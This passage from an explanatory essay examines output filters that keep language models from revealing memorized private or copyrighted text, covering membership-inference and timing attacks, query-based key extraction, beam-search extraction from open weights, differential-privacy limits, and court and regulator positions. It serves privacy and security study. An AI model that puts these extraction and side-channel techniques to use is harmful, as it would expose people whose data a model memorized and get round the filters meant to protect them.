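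However, many detectors are themselves trained models and can leak their own training data. In *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models*, Ali, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied the entity recognizer spaCy after further training on texts they treated as private. In a test on redacting medical documents, their membership inference attack scored 0.70, against 0.5 for guessing. A second attack scored 0.99 by measuring spaCy's processing time for a word, which was measurably different for words already in its vocabulary. In another test, the recognizer memorized a password from a single training phrase.

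These attacks are harder against a chatbot's output filter. The first attack used the recognizer's probability scores and assumed the attacker knew the sentence around the secret, while a chatbot user sees only the masked answer. The timing attack depends on how spaCy stores its vocabulary, and the delays of a large language model would probably hide such small timing differences.

The findings still matter to a hospital that trains a detector on its own records to improve recall, because the detector then depends on private data, though not on the language model's training set. Training it on made-up records would avoid that dependence, but the detector would be less accurate if those records didn't resemble the real ones.

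Detectors don't replace matching filters in any case, because they would let a copied newspaper article through.

### Lists of public or widely repeated text

If everything on a filter's list is public, a match reveals little. GitHub, for example, shows Copilot users where matching code came from, which helps programmers, though the same disclosure would be a leak if the training set were private.

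Limiting the list to text that occurs many times has a similar effect. A phone number that appears once in the training set never gets onto the list, so the filter can't reveal that it was there. Formally, the problem remains, because one more copy can take a phrase over the threshold and change what the filter blocks. In practice, the people most at risk from the side channel are those whose data appear once or twice, and the limit keeps their data off the list.

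A matching filter that lists rare private text may confirm that the text was in the training set, but a filter that omits it may let the model repeat it. The choice is easy for copyright, because the texts that publishers want to protect are usually published. Neither option is good for private data, so the provider has to fall back on detectors or training measures.

A list of protected people can also expose the people on it. In December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT returned an error message instead of writing certain names. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had added a fixed filter for one of these names, that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue the company after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been imprisoned for bribery. The Independent reports that users speculated that another name was blocked because of a request under European data protection law. The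 errors revealed nothing about the training set, but they drew attention to the names the filter was blocking.

The provider must also protect the file that stores the list, because someone who steals a Bloom filter can test guesses against it without querying the provider. Newer defences that keep a store of protected material outside the model have the same weakness. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that suppresses chosen content while the model runs, and warns that the store "must itself be protected" because it is derived from the data to be forgotten.

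### Adding noise to the filter

A developer could make the filter itself differentially private, so that its answers depend only slightly on any one item. The price is that it must sometimes miss a listed text. Let a be the chance that the filter misses a listed item and b the chance that it blocks an unlisted one. Comparing a list that contains the item with one that doesn't, the DP inequality gives

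1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ

A filter that never misses a listed item has a = 0, so b must be at least 1 − δ, and the filter blocks practically everything. If a filter wrongly blocks only 1% of unlisted items, then at ε = 1 it must miss at least 36% of listed ones.

*Differentially Private Set Representations* (Patel, Persiano and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this limit. If both kinds of error have the same maximum probability, that probability is at least (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 27% at ε = 1 and 0.7% at ε = 5. It also gives a compact way to store a set that reaches the limit.

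Simply adding noise to a Bloom filter works much less well. In *DPBloomfilter*, Ke, Liang and colleagues (2025) flip each bit with a fixed probability and show that the answers stay accurate when most queries are for items not in the set. But a matching filter has to recognize the items that are in the set. With seven hash functions and an ε of 1 per bit, each bit has a 73% chance of keeping its value, and the filter recognizes a listed item only if all seven of its bits are unchanged. That happens 11% of the time (0.73^7), even though the combined ε can already be 7. At an ε of 7, the design by Patel and colleagues would miss about one listed item in 1,100.

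Noise with that error rate protects only one n-gram, and a document of 500 tokens puts almost 500 of them on the list. The simplest way to protect the whole document at ε = 5 is to give each n-gram an ε of about 0.01, but this makes the filter's answers barely better than chance. Noise is therefore more promising for a list of separate items, such as phone numbers, than for passages of text.

### Limiting queries

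Recovering a key in the simulation took about 340,000 queries. These would cost about $340 at a tenth of a cent each, but with a limit of 1,000 queries a day they would take almost a year. Query limits are therefore a good defence against this kind of extraction, as long as the attacker can't open more accounts.

They do much less against someone checking one guess, such as whether a particular letter about Nora Whitlock was in the training set, because that takes few queries.

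Defences against attackers who use many accounts can create another leak. Some compare each new query with those of all other users and reject it if it closely resembles an earlier one, so a rejection reveals that somebody else sent something similar. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a defence with 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, and correctly classified all 2,000 from its responses. A provider can avoid this by counting each user's queries without comparing their content across users.

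### Privacy accounting for the whole system

The remaining remedy is to calculate a guarantee that covers every step that uses private data, including those before and after training. This can work for deduplication, but not for a filter that lists the training set exactly, because no finite ε holds for such a filter.

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, followed up the deduplication result with such a calculation. They measure how many records deduplication can change when one record changes, and add the resulting privacy loss to that of the private algorithm. For the simplest algorithms, which add noise once to a finished result, the total is ε(1 + p), where p is up to twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates.

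Hu and colleagues consider the increase in ε small for realistic data, partly because near-duplicates typically make up less than a tenth of a text collection. But the formula depends on the size of the largest group of near-duplicates, not their overall share. If forty directories copy a piano teacher's page, p can be 80, and an ε of 2 becomes 162. Their summary of results also has no figure for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with randomly drawn batches, the method that developers normally use for language models.

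The bound becomes useless for planted data like those in the image test. Hu and colleagues suggest that the system could refuse to train on such a collection, as long as the decision to refuse is also differentially private. They worked this out in full for a different preparation step, which simplifies numerical data.

Developers can at least state what their accounting leaves out. *VaultGemma* specifies that the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is not private. This leaves a real but probably small gap, because developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from common strings in a collection of text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) found that vocabularies can reveal which data sets a developer used, most reliably when the data sets are large. This identifies whole data sets rather than one person's record.

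The privacy accounting also has to match what the software does. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations that affected the libraries' privacy guarantees. Their method runs a program on two data sets that differ in one record, holds the random noise fixed, and checks whether any step that should not depend on the private data behaves differently. A developer could use the same kind of comparison to check whether an output filter depends on the training set.

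## Whether data left in the weights counts as protected

Suppose a model has memorized that Nora Whitlock has epilepsy, and an output filter blocks every answer that would reveal it. People disagree about whether her diagnosis is then protected. One side argues that harm occurs only when information reaches someone, so a system that never reveals the diagnosis protects it. The other side argues that the model still contains the diagnosis, which is protected only as long as nobody can bypass the filter.

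### What happens without the filter

An output filter is separate from the model, so copying the weights does not copy the filter. A developer who publishes a model's weights can publish a filter with them, but anyone who downloads both can run the model without the filter.

Customers who fine-tune a model on the provider's servers still receive filtered answers, but the provider's staff may run a model without its filter, either to test it or to generate training text for the next model. Memorized text could then enter the next model unfiltered.

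The clearest evidence of what unfiltered weights can reveal comes from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper describe an experiment they ran with colleagues, in which the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. The copy was a 99.2% match, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. From the first sentence of *1984*, the model generated hundreds of nearly verbatim pages.

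The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Meta's training data. The model produced some of the characters' names but did not reproduce the text. Two older Llama models of similar size had memorized less of the books that Llama 3.1 reproduced well.

Nobody knows how many other books the model could reproduce. The researchers tested roughly 200 titles, about 0.1% of Books3, a collection of some 200,000 pirated books, and this took more than a year of computing time. Meta can't add a filter to the copies people have already downloaded. For published weights, only measures taken before release, such as deduplication or differential privacy, can help.

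### GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025 a German court ruled that memorized text in a model's weights can itself be an illegal copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple requests, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

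The court largely agreed. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models behind ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o and treated this as a reproduction under copyright law, according to another summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court also ruled against the copies in ChatGPT's answers.

The court ruled that OpenAI could not rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* interprets the ruling to mean that the exception can cover training only if the model doesn't memorize protected works. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. According to the press release quoted in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, this was because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen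 the training data, trained the models and operated them.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter that caught every copy could satisfy the first requirement but not the second, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. To stop storing them unlawfully, OpenAI would have to obtain a licence, remove the lyrics from the models or, it seems, keep the models off German servers.

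Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* suggests that providers may need filters and internal guidelines, along with either licences or retraining for future versions. This is a law firm's advice, not part of the court's order.

A filter might still have changed the outcome. GEMA used ChatGPT's answers to prove that the lyrics were in the model, and its evidence would have been much weaker if a filter had blocked those answers. A lack of such evidence may have affected the English case, in which the High Court ruled in the same month that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* points out that Getty apparently could not show clearly memorized images in the model's output. The two rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to.

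The Munich ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026. *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (Preiss and Hersey, 2025) reported that the appeal would focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics and that the court referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice would clarify the relevant law.

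### Cooper and Grimmelmann on the model as a copy

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of the works it memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that it can. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work in a stable form, from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. A book stored as a computer file meets this definition even though people can't read it without a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann applied the same reasoning to weights that encode a memorized book. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025.

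AI companies prefer to compare a model to a video recorder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable when customers used its recorders to copy television programmes, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses. If the comparison holds, a user who asks a model to reproduce an article is mainly responsible for the copy.

Cooper and Grimmelmann give two reasons to doubt the comparison between a model and Sony's video recorder. First, Sony sold a machine that other people used to make copies, whereas a developer whose model memorizes a book has made a copy itself, and the Sony rule doesn't protect the person who makes the copy. Second, a video recorder works equally well with any programme, but a model can reproduce *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim* because it has memorized only the first.

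On this view, a filter doesn't change whether the model is a copy, but it may help make the copy lawful. US courts have often accepted copies that stay inside a computer system as fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann think an AI company could use this defence, provided the copying does "remain internal to the system". They don't expect filters to be perfect, and they leave open how much protection a company must provide. The defence would have been hard to make for a service when researchers had just recovered most of a novel from it.

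They also reject the reply that only "adversarial" users extract memorized text. A company that processes credit cards can't excuse a data breach by pointing out that the hacker was adversarial, because resisting hackers is part of its job. They leave policymakers to decide whether AI companies should have the same duty.

### Lemley and Cooper on ease of extraction

Two years later, Cooper took a narrower legal position with Lemley. They expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Lemley discloses that he used to represent defendants in some of the AI copyright cases they discuss.

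They start from the requirement that a copy be reasonably permanent. Microsoft Word can produce the text of any novel, but it doesn't contain those novels, since the user has to type every word. Llama 3.1 70B needs only a snippet of *Harry Potter* to produce the rest, so a court would probably find a copy of that book in its weights, but not of *Sandman Slim*, which the researchers could not extract.

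The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the model writes something different 999 times out of 1,000, those 999 texts were not stored in its weights, so it would be odd to treat the one infringing text differently. They hold this conclusion tentatively and concede that the memorized text may still be far more probable than any single alternative, which makes it look more like something the model has stored.

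The number of tries also depends on what an attacker can control. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of continuing a prompt with a particular 50-token passage. An attacker who samples at random needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A 0.1% chance over 50 tokens averages about 87% per token (0.001^(1/50)), so the passage may well be the most probable continuation. Beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds, could produce it on the first try.

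A person who has downloaded the weights can use beam search, but a chatbot customer usually can't. The same passage can therefore be easy to extract from a published model but hard to get from a commercial service. A test based on ease of extraction needs to specify which user's effort it measures.

Lemley and Cooper give filters more weight than the Munich court did. US law ignores trivial (*de minimis*) copying, and courts consider how noticeable the copied work is. A film can show a protected picture briefly in the background without infringing. If a company's safeguards make a memorized book practically impossible to extract, a court might treat the copy in the weights as trivial too. No court has yet applied the rule to a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found *de minimis* arguments usually fail.

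The argument would not help developers who publish their weights, because there is no filter between the model and its users. If the model contains a copy of a book, each download makes another copy, so these developers could owe more in damages. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for this difference. They would prefer a law that ignores copies nobody ever receives and focuses on the model's outputs.

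Copyright holders can also ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times requested the destruction of GPT models that contain its articles. A filter would not satisfy such an order. Lemley and Cooper think courts have good reasons not to order destruction, but warn that removing a work from a trained model is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

### When a model holds personal data

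The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the processing of personal data, which includes storing it. If Nora Whitlock's diagnosis is in a model's weights, the provider needs a legal basis for keeping the model, even if the diagnosis never appears in an answer. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR covers only the training data and the system's inputs and outputs.

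Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the relationships between them, not information about identifiable people. People could therefore exercise their data protection rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. On this view, a reliable filter could be a full answer to a complaint.

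The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected such a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024 that December and said regulators should decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. When assessing these risks, regulators have to consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

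Suppose a model reveals Whitlock's diagnosis in one of every 100 answers to a certain question, and an output filter catches 99.9% of these leaks. A customer would see the diagnosis in one answer in 100,000, but someone running the weights without the filter would see it in one in 100. The Board explains that measures applied to outputs can reduce the risk from queries without affecting the risk of direct extraction.

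The Board also tells regulators to consider who has access to the model. A company that keeps its weights on well-guarded servers therefore has a better case than one that publishes them. But the Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and even a disclosure rate of one in 100,000 answers would mean ten disclosures in a million answers.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) make a similar distinction. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and the guidelines explain how its data protection treaty, Convention 108+, applies to language models. They class memorization and extraction as risks of the model, and deployment and user interaction as risks of the system around it. Under the guidelines, organizations should assess both. A filter belongs to the system, so an organization that relied on one would still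 have to account for what the model has memorized.

The draft also warns that an assessment doesn't make a system lawful. If safeguards are not enough, the organization may have to redesign the system or stop using it. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) reported in September that the responsible committee was moving towards adopting the guidelines at its November meeting. The guidelines would supplement the treaty without changing it.

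EU rules may become more favourable to AI companies. In 2026 the member states backed a change to the GDPR. The privacy campaign group noyb opposes the change and describes it in *AI* (2026) as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

### The argument that only outputs matter

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, makes the most direct case against treating weights as personal data. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues that a model has no record of Whitlock that anyone could look up. He says it has probabilities for sequences of tokens, and most of what it writes about people is new text, some of it false. He also argues that US privacy law generally makes companies liable for disclosing, misusing or failing to safeguard information, not for having statistical patterns in a model's weights.

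Filters are central to this argument because, if the law is concerned with disclosure, a measure that prevents it deals with the legal problem. Stout accepts that filters and other safeguards can't guarantee that nothing will leak, but he thinks strict rules would hold back useful technology to prevent a rare harm.

He is right that a false statement about someone doesn't show that a model memorized anything. His evidence that memorization is rare is weaker. He derives a rate of about 0.1% from Carlini and colleagues' study of GPT-2, but they checked only a small part of the model's outputs, so 0.1% is a minimum.

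A low average rate is also little comfort to the people whose data a model has memorized. Stout thinks that people with a large online presence, such as academics and journalists, are most at risk, and that models rarely reproduce a private person's details if they appear only once. The experiments with planted contact details support him on this point, but they also show that the risk grows quickly when the same details appear several times, which can easily happen to someone who is not a public figure.

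The argument that filtering protects data left in the weights is strongest for a model that stays behind a well-tested service. It is much weaker for published weights, because the developer can't control what happens after release. Its strength also depends on where the provider operates. California amended its consumer privacy law in 2024 to state that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A provider there could still argue that its filter makes the system incapable of this, but would need strong evidence.

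### Whether a filter answers an erasure request

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. Deleting Whitlock's record from the training set is straightforward, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Since retraining is expensive and unlearning is unreliable, a provider may prefer to respond to her erasure request by filtering the model's output.

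Whether filtering counts as erasure depends on whether the model contains personal data. If Hamburg's data protection authority is right that it doesn't, there is nothing in the weights to erase, and Whitlock can only demand that the system stop revealing her diagnosis. If the model does contain her data, a filter hides the data without erasing it.

In its 2025 guidance, France's regulator, the CNIL, prefers retraining where this is proportionate, but otherwise accepts output filters if the provider can show that they work. It recommends general rules against generating personal data rather than a list of people who have complained. With general rules, the provider doesn't have to keep a record of who asked to be forgotten.

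A filter for one fact about one person can also be hard to build. In 2024, noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure who wanted OpenAI to correct or erase a false date of birth that ChatGPT gave for him. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the date only by blocking all information about him. The date was an error rather than memorized text, but suppressing a true fact would raise the same difficulty.

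Developers of open models have even fewer options. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't make people delete the old one.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In 2024, OpenAI blocked certain names in ChatGPT without deleting them from its models. Ars Technica reported that the names caused no errors for developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface. The block was part of the chat product, and the models could still produce the names.

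The block also affected people who had nothing to do with the original complaints. One of the names was "David Mayer", which many people share, and OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. A user with a blocked name could not get ChatGPT to write a letter that included it. A blocked name in a document or on a web page could also interrupt an unrelated task, such as a summary.

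Nor would a block on Nora Whitlock's name stop ChatGPT from revealing the diagnosis of "the woman at 14 Quarry Lane".
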